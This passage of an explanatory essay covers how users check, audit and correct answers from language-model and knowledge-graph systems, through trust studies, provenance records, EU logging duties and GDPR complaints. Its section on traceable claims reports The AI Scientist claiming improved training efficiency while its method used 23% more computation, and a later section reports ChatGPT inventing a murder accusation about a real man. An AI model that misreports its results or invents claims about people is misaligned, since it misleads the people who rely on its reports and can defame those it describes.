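The product did not save the model's first version of each query, so nobody can tell how many mistakes participants corrected before submitting. In the recordings with usable sound, positive remarks during a task did not reliably predict a correct answer. Asking users whether they were satisfied would therefore reveal little about whether they had checked the query properly.

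Newer models can help with the checking. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to fix errors in complex queries, and let them use ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, for most of the tasks. Participants finished 32 of 43 tasks with ChatGPT and 5 of 16 with only a search engine. Finishing a task did not guarantee a correct repair, and each person had only one task without ChatGPT, so Sullivan and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory.

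Nearly three quarters of the prompts asked for help with understanding the query or with a limited step. Few people handed over the whole problem, and some withheld information from ChatGPT so that they would stay responsible for the solution. Asking ChatGPT to explain a formal query is a promising way to make it readable, but the explanation could be wrong even if the query exactly records what the database did.

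### Trusting an answer because it came from a database

People also trust a system because of how it is designed. *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 practitioners using LinkQ, in which a language model writes a SPARQL query and a knowledge graph supplies the results. One participant said, "I would never trust this answer from ChatGPT", and explained that LinkQ's answer did not come from the model's training.

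That participant was right about where the data came from, but the query could still be wrong. In an earlier test on questions with known answers, LinkQ was right on 75% of those that required several steps and 54% of those that combined conditions.

The researchers warned participants that LinkQ would make mistakes and demonstrated one. The screen showed the query, a diagram of it, descriptions of the entities in the query, and a chart of what the system was doing at each stage. Even so, participants often accepted wrong answers, and some invented reasons for them. When LinkQ returned *Gladiator* as the best-picture winner for 2023, one person thought the recent sequel might explain the answer.

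Another participant asked about security flaws in Google Chrome, and LinkQ wrongly returned nothing. The participant decided that this made sense because Chrome was well supported and probably had no flaws. But the empty result meant only that the query had found no matching facts. Taking it as evidence that Chrome had no flaws is the same mistake as concluding that Tindra has no base because the KB does not list one.

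How people checked answers depended on their experience with knowledge graphs. Those who knew them well studied the query and its diagram, but tended to believe the answer if the structure looked sensible. Before running the query, one was already certain the answer would be correct. Those with little experience almost never looked at the query first. One said an answer with a clickable source would be enough.

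Seven of the 14 participants followed links to the stored entries, and five cross-checked the answer against related facts. Four accepted answers without trying to verify them, more often with a cybersecurity knowledge graph that most participants had never used. Li and colleagues suspect that the chart of the system's progress, which was also the participants' favourite feature, encouraged misplaced trust the most. The study had no comparison group without the chart, so this interpretation is reasonable but untested.

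The LinkQ result is still a reason for caution about studies that only ask people to rate explanations. High ratings show that people like an explanation, but the LinkQ participants also liked a chart that may have made them less careful. In *Explaining Natural Language Query Results* (2020), 22 non-experts scored explanations of where answers came from for relevance and clarity. In *InteracSPARQL* (2025), 20 people with graduate-level education rated descriptions of SPARQL queries and favoured the full version of the system.

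In *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018) looked at results as well as opinions. They described each query in ordinary language and highlighted the table cells it used. In experiments that included workers recruited online, they found that these explanations made the question-answering system more accurate.

### Citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) studied how citations affected trust among 303 people recruited online. Each person asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the software replaced the relevant citations with random ones from earlier participants' questions.

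Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase is small compared with the variation in individual ratings, which was typically more than two points, and five citations did not clearly raise trust more than one did. The analysis treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the effect look more certain than it is.

According to the paper's summary, even random citations increased trust, but the detailed results are less clear. After allowing for participants' backgrounds, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. This leaves a gain of about 0.13 points for random citations, which could easily be due to chance. When people had checked a random citation, their trust averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without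 citations.

Participants checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). Even this overstates how much they checked, because the study counted holding the mouse over a citation number to reveal a web address, whether or not anyone opened or read the page. More people checked at least once when there were five citations (59 of 101) than when there was one (24 of 96), perhaps because the mouse was more likely to pass over one of the five by accident.

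Participants had less trust in the answers they checked than in those they didn't. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or seeing the source's address may have caused the doubts. Their trust in later answers did not measurably fall after they checked a random citation, so one irrelevant citation was apparently not enough to make them suspicious of the whole system.

### When sources help people reject a wrong answer

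Ding and colleagues measured trust without testing whether it was deserved. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 US adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Participants answered difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Before answering, they saw an answer from Theta, an invented AI system that was right half the time. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

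| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers so often partly because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study. The wrong answers therefore often matched what participants already believed.

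Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources were more useful: they increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones by ten percentage points. But AI search products usually show both, and people who saw both accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, almost as many as when they saw the answer alone.

People were also more confident after a wrong answer from Theta when it came with an explanation and sources. Their average confidence was 5.61 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.92 when the answer appeared alone. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 25.6%, and people who ask fewer questions are less likely to discover that an answer was a guess.

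Each of the 308 participants saw four answers with links, and 189 never clicked on any of the links. Participants clicked at least one link in about 26% of these answers. This is well above the 9.8% in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, even though clicking takes more effort than moving a mouse. The tasks may explain the difference, because Kim and colleagues asked people to submit a correct answer, while Ding and colleagues only asked for a rating.

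When Theta was wrong, people who clicked the links gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. Those who clicked also took about twice as long. They may have been more careful to begin with, which could explain part of the difference in accuracy. Their 37.0% was still below the 50% expected from guessing, although the sources mostly contained accurate and relevant information.

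People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). One of Theta's wrong answers included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and they were about different questions from the rest, so some of the gap may come from the questions.

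A contradiction in an explanation is useful because readers can notice it without opening anything or understanding a query language. But a fluent explanation of a wrong answer often contains no contradiction. These explanations also gave reasons to believe the answer rather than describing how the model had produced it, so their consistency was not evidence of a sound process.

### Experts and lay users

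Ten of LinkQ's 14 users made some effort to verify answers, while most of the people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked a link. This doesn't establish that people check databases more carefully than chatbots, because LinkQ's users were data and AI professionals who had just watched the system make a mistake, and the other participants came from a general online panel. Giving LinkQ to that panel, or cited answers to the professionals, could reverse the difference.

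Expertise in these studies can mean knowing a query language such as SPARQL or knowing the subject of the question, and someone can have one without the other. The LinkQ user who accepted that Chrome had no security flaws worked in cybersecurity. Knowing a query language helped people inspect the query, but it could also make them overconfident when the query had a familiar structure. STEPS removed much of the need for that knowledge, and people without SQL experience did well with the system.

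The evidence best supports showing ordinary users of a hard system a short series of plain statements that they can correct. With soft systems, users agreed with wrong answers least when they were shown sources without a persuasive explanation. This effect depended on the sources being real and relevant, and commercial products don't always provide such sources.

### What a reader who checks would find

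Kim and colleagues took their links from Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, and found that all of them were real and relevant to the question. They also describe less favourable evaluations of other products. One found that popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made statements that their sources did not support. Another found that ChatGPT invented references in answers about medicine. These products have since changed, so their current error rates may differ, but the findings are still a reason to check citations.

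Such evaluations measure whether a source supports an answer, not whether the answer came from it. The experiments on trust show how easily users can confuse the two, because none of the citations had helped to produce the answers. Ding and colleagues searched Google for pages that matched answers ChatGPT had already given. Kim and colleagues attached Perplexity's links to answers that ChatGPT had written separately. Participants could not have discovered this, even by reading every page.

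A reader who only wants to know whether an answer is true may not mind if the model answered from memory instead of from the page it cites, as long as the page is reliable. It matters when the facts change, because the model can keep giving the old answer and citing the page after someone has updated it. Checking the source before the update would have shown that the page supported the answer, but not that the answer would stay the same when the page changed.

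Checking a database answer can reveal more. To verify where the 2019 Wimbledon champion was born, LinkQ users opened the entry for Novak Djokovic, confirmed that he had won that year, and then looked up his birthplace, retracing both links in the query by hand. A user who did the same for Mira could open Norda's entry and confirm that she founded the company and that it is based in Oslo. This would also expose the Stavanger mistake, since there would be no company entry to open, but it would not reveal that Tindra was missing.

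## What an audit trail has to record

A user who retraces the links behind the answer "Oslo" can check only what the system displayed. Finding out that Tindra had no stored base, or that the system guessed one, requires a record the system saved while producing the answer.

The stages of the answer determine what belongs in that record. Suppose a system looks up what it can in Mira's KB, predicts missing links, searches a collection of passages for any company without a stored base, and has a language model write the answer. Its record might look like this, with invented scores and version numbers:

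| Stage | Saved entry |
|---|---|
| Question as received | "In which cities are the companies Mira founded based?", 3 March, 10:02 |
| Query | founded(Mira, *x*) and based_in(*x*, *c*) |
| Versions | KB snapshot 41, passage index 12, link predictor 3, language model and its settings |
| Lookup | Oslo, from t1 with t3 and from t2 with t4; no stored base for Tindra |
| Prediction | Bergen 0.54, from t5 and a guessed based_in(Tindra, Bergen); Trondheim 0.31; cut-off 0.50 |
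| Passage search | "Where is Tindra based?"; Stavanger passage 0.96, Bergen passage 0.80; limit of one passage |
| Text given to the model | the lookup and prediction results, and the Stavanger passage |
| Answer | "Oslo, and probably Bergen" |
| Claim: Oslo | entailed; evidence t1 with t3, or t2 with t4 |
| Claim: Bergen | predicted; evidence t5 and one guessed link; no passage |

A system that works only with embeddings has no formal query, so it would have to save the question's vector instead. An auditor could repeat the search with that vector but couldn't read it.

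An audit trail that keeps the question next to the query lets a reader notice a misreading, such as a query for Mira's own home. The lookup entry also records that Tindra's base is missing, which a provenance polynomial for Oslo would not include.

Candidate passages that narrowly missed the cut-off are also worth saving. An auditor who saw only the Stavanger passage might conclude that no text supported Bergen, even though the second-ranked passage did.

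An audit trail needs to record the search results and the text given to the model separately, because software can lose text between the two stages. In a test of 250 questions, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, found that the search selected text containing the answer for 221, but the software dropped that text before it reached the model in 118 of those cases. A log of search results alone would have listed a useful source for those 118 questions, although the model never received the text containing the answer. A repaired version of the software kept that text in all 221 cases.

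The evidence for Oslo and Bergen in this record shows provenance because it comes from the lookup and prediction stages. If the model wrote a sentence from a passage, a link to the passage would show only that the passage supports the sentence. To show provenance, the developer would also have to save something like the model's predictions with and without the passage.

### Describing the record in a standard form

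Different companies will store such records in different ways, which makes them hard to exchange. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), from the organisation that sets many web standards, defines a common model with three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as the question, a triple, a passage or the answer.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. One of the standard's own examples is running a SPARQL query.
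- An agent bears some responsibility for what happened. Here the agents could include the link-prediction software and the company that runs it.

Named relations connect them. Part of the record for Bergen would look like this in a simplified form of the standard's notation:

```
used(prediction, t5)
used(prediction, predictor_weights_3)
wasGeneratedBy(bergen, prediction)
wasDerivedFrom(bergen, t5)
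wasAssociatedWith(prediction, predictor_software)
used(writing, stavanger_passage)
wasGeneratedBy(answer, writing)
```

The record has no line marking the answer as derived from the Stavanger passage, although the writing activity used it. W3C explains the difference between use and derivation with a painter who uses some paint in a mixture but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting is not derived from that paint. The standard doesn't specify how to establish a derivation, so a developer could mark every retrieved passage as a source of the answer and still produce a well-formed record.

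PROV's requirement that an entity have fixed aspects is useful when a KB changes. If an editor moves Velo from Oslo to Trondheim, the KB before the edit and the KB after it are separate entities, and the record has to identify the one used for the answer. PROV also lets a developer group descriptions into a "bundle" with its own provenance, such as which software wrote the record and when.

Ozturk and Aydiner point out that PROV can express that an answer came from a document, but not whether the document supports a particular claim in the answer. The standard allows extensions, so a developer could add a relation for support, along with the labels "entailed" and "predicted".

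### Replaying an answer and explaining it

Replaying an answer means running the same question through the same system again, while explaining it means identifying what it depended on. A perfect replay could return Bergen with a score of 0.54 every time without showing that Tindra's base was a guess. Someone with the saved triples for Oslo could explain that answer even after the developers had replaced the system.

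Ozturk and Aydiner make a related distinction between restoring evidence and re-deriving it. Restoring it means retrieving the exact documents or triples listed in the record and confirming that their versions match, which requires only the old evidence. Re-deriving it means rerunning the old selection process and getting the same evidence, which requires the old knowledge base, index, models and settings.

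Updated data is the most obvious obstacle to replay, and the entry "KB snapshot 41" helps only if somebody kept that snapshot. Approximate search is another obstacle, because software that groups embeddings often starts from random points. Rebuilding an index from the same passages can therefore change which ones a search skips, so keeping the index itself is safer than rebuilding it.

Retraining can change the link predictor's answers, as the tests with different seeds and processors showed, but the language model's answers can vary even without retraining. At a setting called temperature zero, the model should always choose the most probable next token and so repeat its answer. Ozturk and Aydiner cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at this setting produced 80 different outputs. This kind of variation came mostly from low-level calculations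 whose results depended on how many requests the computer processed together. Changing those calculations made all 1,000 outputs identical but slowed the model down. Most outside auditors could not control these details, so they need a record from the original run.

### Measuring whether claims can be traced

The problem grows with deep research agents, which plan a search, read many sources and write a long report. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that checking such a report should take far less effort than producing it. They propose storing a graph that leads from sources through reasoning steps to claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts". They define four measures of how well the result can be audited:

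| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage (PCov) | claims with a complete path back to sources ÷ all claims |
| Provenance soundness (PSnd) | citations whose source entails the claim ÷ all citations |
| Contradiction transparency (CTran) | conflicts between sources that the system reports ÷ all such conflicts |
| Audit effort (AEff) | average minutes an expert needs to check a claim |

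Their example is a report on whether RAG makes long answers more accurate. It has four sources and makes three claims: that RAG is 14–18% more accurate, that it is the preferred design for all factual tasks, and that the improvement holds across model sizes and domains. Only the claim about accuracy can be traced, so PCov is 1/3. Only one of the four citations supports its claim, so PSnd is 1/4. The report mentions none of the conflicts, so CTran is 0. With a full graph, all three measures rise to 1.

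Rasheed and colleagues constructed this example and tested no system, so the improvement only illustrates the measures. The example also departs from their definition of CTran, because each of its two hidden conflicts is between a source and a claim, not between two sources.

For Mira's record, PCov is an informative 0.5, because Oslo has a complete path and Bergen does not, since no source contains the guessed link. PSnd has a larger problem because it tests each citation separately. No single triple entails Oslo, so all four of its citations would fail, even though t1 and t3 together prove the answer, as do t2 and t4. Testing such groups of sources together would fix this.

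Despite its name, provenance soundness measures whether the cited sources support the answer, so post-rationalised citations could receive a perfect score. CTran is also difficult to calculate in practice because it requires a list of every conflict among the sources, including those the system missed.

The strongest evidence in the paper for keeping more than an ordinary log comes from The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes research papers. Its task was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while maintaining accuracy. It reported "improved training efficiency", although its method needed 23% more computation. The log recorded which code had run, but evaluators spent hours working out how the system had reached that conclusion. A graph showing that the efficiency claim was based only on accuracy figures would have made the mistake easier to find.

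However, a model also writes each reasoning step in such a graph, so the steps may not describe what influenced the result any better than the models' own reports did in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Rasheed and colleagues also expect automated checks to take milliseconds per claim and cost less than the errors they prevent, but they measured neither the time nor the cost.

### The Knowledge Layer Model

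The Knowledge Layer Model is an open specification for a record attached to every answer. Nage AI, which Ozturk founded and Aydiner advises, maintains the specification and built the systems tested.

The record links claims to evidence and gives every value a status: measured, heuristic, synthesized or unavailable. If the system could not measure something, the record must mark the value as missing and include the reason, rather than enter a zero. For Mira's question, this would distinguish a predictor that gave Bergen a score of zero from a predictor that was offline.

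The specification has six cumulative levels. The lowest requires a structured record without invented values. Higher levels add details of the run, links from claims to evidence, and separate assessments of confidence and policy. At the highest level, an outsider can check the record's integrity, but passing that check does not establish that the answer is true or that the evidence is still available.

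Ozturk and Aydiner report several failures:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Word overlap as a measure of support | AUC of 0.008; the minimum was 0.65 |
| Contradiction detector on constructed examples | flagged 52 of 59 contradicted claims and 3 of 26 supported ones |
| Broader version of the detector on live answers | flagged 33 of 59 invented answers and 46 of 137 clean ones |
| Checks on one production record | 1 passed, 3 failed, 2 could not be measured |
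| Storing documents as changes to a model's weights | 0 of 15 questions answered |

The overlap score was supposed to be higher for claims that the evidence didn't mention than for claims it contradicted. It was lower in nearly every pair, because contradictory sentences can share almost all their words, as "Tindra is based in Oslo" and "Tindra is based in Bergen" do. Contradicted claims even scored higher on average than supported ones, 0.890 against 0.780.

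According to Ozturk's review in October 2026, the live system still recorded this score with the status "measured", although the score didn't affect the system's confidence value or label. The status is accurate because software calculated the score, but a reader could easily mistake the score for a measurement of support.

The production record had a valid signature, which shows that someone with the right key signed it. But the verification software could not confirm that the contents matched what had been signed, and four values were missing without the required reason. So a valid signature alone is weak evidence that a record is usable.

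A scoring program in Ozturk and Aydiner's research counted a short answer as correct when it appeared inside a longer number, such as "6" in "16". They could not correct the results of an experiment on model size because nobody had kept the model's original outputs.

A more favourable test changed a value in a source document, and all five answers then contained the new value. The rest of that experiment was incomplete. The specification's most important features for auditors also remain proposals. Ozturk and Aydiner have not tested whether anyone can restore or re-derive evidence after an update, or had people judge whether the linked evidence supports the claims.

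### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some logging compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Answering questions about companies would not by itself make a system high-risk, but a bank that used such a system to help assess loan applicants might well be covered.

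High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. According to Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* page, providers (the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, have the same minimum and must also monitor the system's operation, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

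None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for Annex I systems now apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the heavier than expected burden on companies to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

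Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, aai-institute's *Record keeping* guide notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record, so companies have to work this out from the system's risks and purpose. The article doesn't expressly require a system to save its KB version or to label Bergen as a guess.

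*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from how people delegate and oversee the work. On this view, a record for Mira's question should also show whether an employee saw that Bergen was a prediction before sending a contract there.

### Storage, privacy and unread logs

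Audit records take fairly little storage. If each one takes 10 kilobytes, a system that answers a million questions a day would need about 1.8 terabytes for six months. Keeping everything needed for replay can take much more. An index of 8.8 million passages, with 1,024 numbers per passage and four bytes per number, takes about 36 gigabytes. Saving a full copy every day for six months would take 6.6 terabytes, not counting old knowledge bases and models. Saving only the changes would reduce this, but a company that cannot store everything needed for full replay can still keep enough to explain its answers.

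Privacy is harder to deal with. A question can reveal the user's illness or a colleague's name, and retrieved passages may contain personal data that someone later has a right to have erased. Articles 19 and 26 both make their six-month minimum subject to data protection law. In the system Ozturk and Aydiner examined, removing a document from live use did not show that every copy was gone, and they had not established what should happen to a signed record when someone withdraws its evidence.

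One compromise is to save a passage's identifier and a digest, a short code calculated from its text. An auditor who later obtains the passage can use the digest to check whether it has changed. But the text cannot be recovered from the digest, so if every copy has been erased, the auditor can no longer judge whether the passage supported the answer.

A company can also collect records that nobody reads. Ozturk and Aydiner warn of "audit-washing", in which records and signatures make a system look accountable although nobody has examined them properly. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

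Nobody needs to read every record if people can search them by the evidence each answer used. When an editor corrects t4, for instance, the company could list every past answer that depended on it.

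## How a wrong answer can be challenged and corrected

Suppose Mira reads the answer "Oslo, and probably Bergen" and complains that both cities are wrong. Norda and Velo have moved from Oslo to Trondheim, and Tindra has moved there from Bergen, so the correct answer is now just Trondheim. How the company running the system can fix the answer depends on where the system got each city.

| Origin of the wrong city | What to change | What may remain |
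|---|---|---|
| An outdated triple | the triple | embeddings trained on the old fact |
| A misread question | the query | the parser's tendency to misread similar questions |
| A predicted link | no record to edit; exclude the guess or retrain | the pattern that led to the guess |
| A retrieved passage | the passage and its embedding | other passages, and the model's memory |
| The model's memory | the model's weights, or the text in its prompt | the old answer to differently worded questions |

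### Stored facts and misread questions

Oslo is the easier city to correct because it came from stored triples. Its polynomial, t1·t3 + t2·t4, shows that an editor has to change both t3 and t4, since either one alone would keep Oslo in the answer. The editor should also replace the old city rather than add the new one beside it, or a query could return both. If the KB copies its addresses from a company register, someone has to correct the register too, or the next import may bring Oslo back.

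A misread question needs a different fix. If the system had answered "Stavanger" because the parser produced a query for where Mira herself is based, the triple behind the answer would be true, and deleting it would only damage the KB. Someone has to rewrite the query and then check whether the parser makes the same mistake with questions about other founders.

### Predicted links and old embeddings

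The link predictor predicted Bergen, so there is no stored triple to edit. An editor can add based_in(Tindra, Trondheim), and a lookup will then return Trondheim. But Bergen's link predictor score is still 0.54, above the cut-off of 0.50, so the new answer would be "Trondheim, and probably Bergen".

The developer could stop the system from guessing a base for any company that already has one, but would then lose correct guesses about companies with several offices. The developer could instead exclude the pair Tindra and Bergen, but an ordinary KB contains only positive statements, so this would require a separate list. The exclusion would also fix only this one guess. If the model tends to place suppliers of fish farms in Bergen, it will do the same with the next supplier.

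Retraining on the corrected knowledge base might change the pattern, but it can also change answers that nobody complained about, as Méroué and colleagues showed in experiments with different random seeds.

Systems that answer entirely from embeddings, such as GQE and Query2Box, don't look up triples while answering, so they need retraining even when the error was a stored fact. EmQL does search the triples, so a developer can remove the rows for t3 and t4 and build new ones from the existing embeddings of Norda, Velo and Trondheim. The search can use the new rows immediately. But the embeddings of Norda and Velo still reflect training on the old facts, which could affect any guesses EmQL makes about either one.

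### Editing a fact memory

Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Facts as Experts*, tested whether people could correct a language model by editing a separate memory of triples. Their model reads a question with a blank at the end and turns it into a query vector. It uses this vector to find the best-matching entry in the memory, such as the one for Norda and based_in, and retrieves the objects stored there. It then combines two vectors:

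```
final vector = λ × (vector from the language model)
             + (1 − λ) × (vector from the fact memory)
```

The weight λ is the model's estimate of the chance that the memory has no relevant fact. Changing Norda's entry from Oslo to Trondheim directly changes only the vector retrieved from the memory. If λ is too high, the language model's own vector can still lead it to answer Oslo.

Adding facts worked fairly well. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions.

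| Facts needed for the answers | FreebaseQA | WebQuestionsSP |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden throughout | 38.7 | 32.3 |
| Hidden in training, then added to the memory | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Available throughout | 56.5 | 40.7 |

Without any retraining, the added facts recovered about half of the lost accuracy on FreebaseQA and about four fifths on WebQuestionsSP.

Correcting facts was much harder. When Verga and colleagues replaced every answer in the FreebaseQA test with a plausible alternative and edited the memory to match, the model gave the new answer to only 30% of the questions. They attribute this to conflict between the edited facts and what the language model had learned from text. That may not be the whole explanation, because even before the edits, only 61% of the test questions had a fact in the memory linking them to their answers. They also don't report how often the model returned the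 old answer instead of some other wrong one. They describe deleting knowledge as harder still and leave it to future research.

More recent models are better at following corrected text. In the substitution tests by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the edited passages even when it could recall the original number.

### Removing or replacing a document

Suppose the answer "Bergen" had come instead from the passage about Tindra's move in 2021. To remove that passage, the developer has to delete its text and embedding from the index, along with any saved search results that include it. Search software often splits a page into overlapping passages, so the same sentence may be in more than one. Deleting the original web page does not remove copies already in the index.

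Once the company has deleted every copy of the passage, the system cannot retrieve it. But the search will return the next passage on the list, which could be the one about another company in Stavanger. The language model may also produce "Bergen" because of its training data, so Mira could get the same wrong answer with no document left to dispute.

When a fact is outdated, it is therefore better to replace the passage than to delete it. A new passage stating that Tindra has moved from Bergen to Trondheim gives the model the current fact to use. This approach worked in the small test by Ozturk and Aydiner. If the encoder stays the same, the developer needs to compute a new embedding only for the changed passage. If the encoder changes, the whole collection needs new embeddings, because embeddings from different encoders are not comparable.

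Replacement is less suitable when someone wants a private fact removed, because there may be nothing they want the system to state instead.

### Changing the model's weights

Model editing changes some of a model's weights so that it answers a particular question differently. Unlearning trains a model to stop producing certain information. Both try to correct the model itself, but unlike t4 in the KB, a fact in the model does not occupy one identifiable place in the weights. A correct answer to one question is therefore weak evidence that the old fact is gone.

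To check an edit about Tindra, a developer should ask where the company is based in several different wordings, and also ask which companies are based in Bergen. Questions about unrelated companies would show whether the edit had damaged other answers. The developer should repeat these checks after any further training.

Verga and colleagues raised the problem of damage in 2020 while exploring how well a few training steps on written facts would update an ordinary language model and what the model would lose. Changing weights can also fail to add the intended knowledge, as it did when Ozturk and Aydiner tried to store documents that way. However, their test is weak evidence of how well unlearning removes facts.

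### Rights under the GDPR

Mira also needs a way to make the company act. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people several rights over their personal data, but some apply only when somebody makes a decision about the person.

| Provision | What it gives the person | Does it need a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | access to the data an organisation holds and information about its sources | no |
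| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | an explanation of an automated decision | generally yes |
| GDPR Article 16 | correction of inaccurate data | no |
| GDPR Article 22 | protection from fully automated decisions with serious effects | yes |
| AI Act Article 86 | an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output | yes |

If someone only asks where Mira's companies are based, nobody is making a decision about her. She could still rely on Articles 15 and 16 of the GDPR if the answer contains her personal data. Whether it does may be disputed, because the GDPR protects people and an office address is mainly information about a company. Her claim would be stronger if the system gave the wrong city for her own home.

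Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

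An answer can become part of such a decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that automated credit scoring counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make or end a contract. If a lender's software refused Mira a loan because the system had placed Tindra in Bergen, she could argue that the system's answer also counts as an automated decision, although the ruling concerned a score, not a factual answer.

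Article 22 could change, though a draft that EU member states discussed in spring 2026 dropped a proposal to weaken it, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

### What an explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out what people can demand under Article 15(1)(h). A mobile operator had refused a phone contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment found that she could not afford €10 a month. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score suggesting very good credit, which contradicted the assessment the operator had used.

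The Court ruled that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which of her personal data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The agency also had to explain any difference between the result it stated and the one actually used.

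The words "actually applied" mean this requires provenance, not just support. If a link predictor had placed Tindra in Bergen, the lender could not comply by finding an article that mentioned Bergen. A list of embeddings would be accurate but unreadable. A better explanation would be, "Our system guessed that Tindra is based in Bergen. If it had used Trondheim, we would have approved your loan." The lender would have to rerun the decision with Trondheim to check whether the second sentence was true.

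An explanation of this kind doesn't establish where Tindra is. The Court treated checking the accuracy of the underlying data as a separate matter, covered by the general right of access in Article 15. It said people need that access to exercise other rights, including the right to correction under Article 16.

Companies can't refuse an explanation simply by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. The Court found that Austria could not apply a law that generally excluded access in such cases.

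### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

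Unlike Article 22, this right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help Mira if a bank employee had refused her loan after reading the system's answer. But it would entitle her to an explanation, not a correction. The right applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes that the GDPR's right to an explanation takes priority where both could apply.

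The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027. Until then, people probably cannot make much use of Article 86. Even after that date, the Act will cover most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly.

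### Complaints about false statements by chatbots

The privacy organisation noyb filed two complaints against OpenAI that test how the GDPR applies when a chatbot makes a false statement about someone and no decision is involved.

The first complaint, from April 2024, concerns a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT gave for the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. According to Fortune (2024), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told Schrems it could not stop ChatGPT from producing the wrong date and did not disclose what data had led to it. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* cites the rights to correction and to information about sources.

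The Austrian authority first tried to settle the complaint. It then concluded that the case was not for Austria alone to decide, and by January 2025 a complaints unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling it, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The complaint was still pending in late October 2026, two and a half years after noyb filed it, as noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page shows.

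The second complaint concerns a more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who has never been accused of any crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The story was invented, but it correctly stated his home town and that he has three sons. In the complaint, noyb (2025) asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about Holmen. The Irish authority has since taken the lead. In late November 2026, noyb listed the case as pending and had recorded no new step since June 2025.

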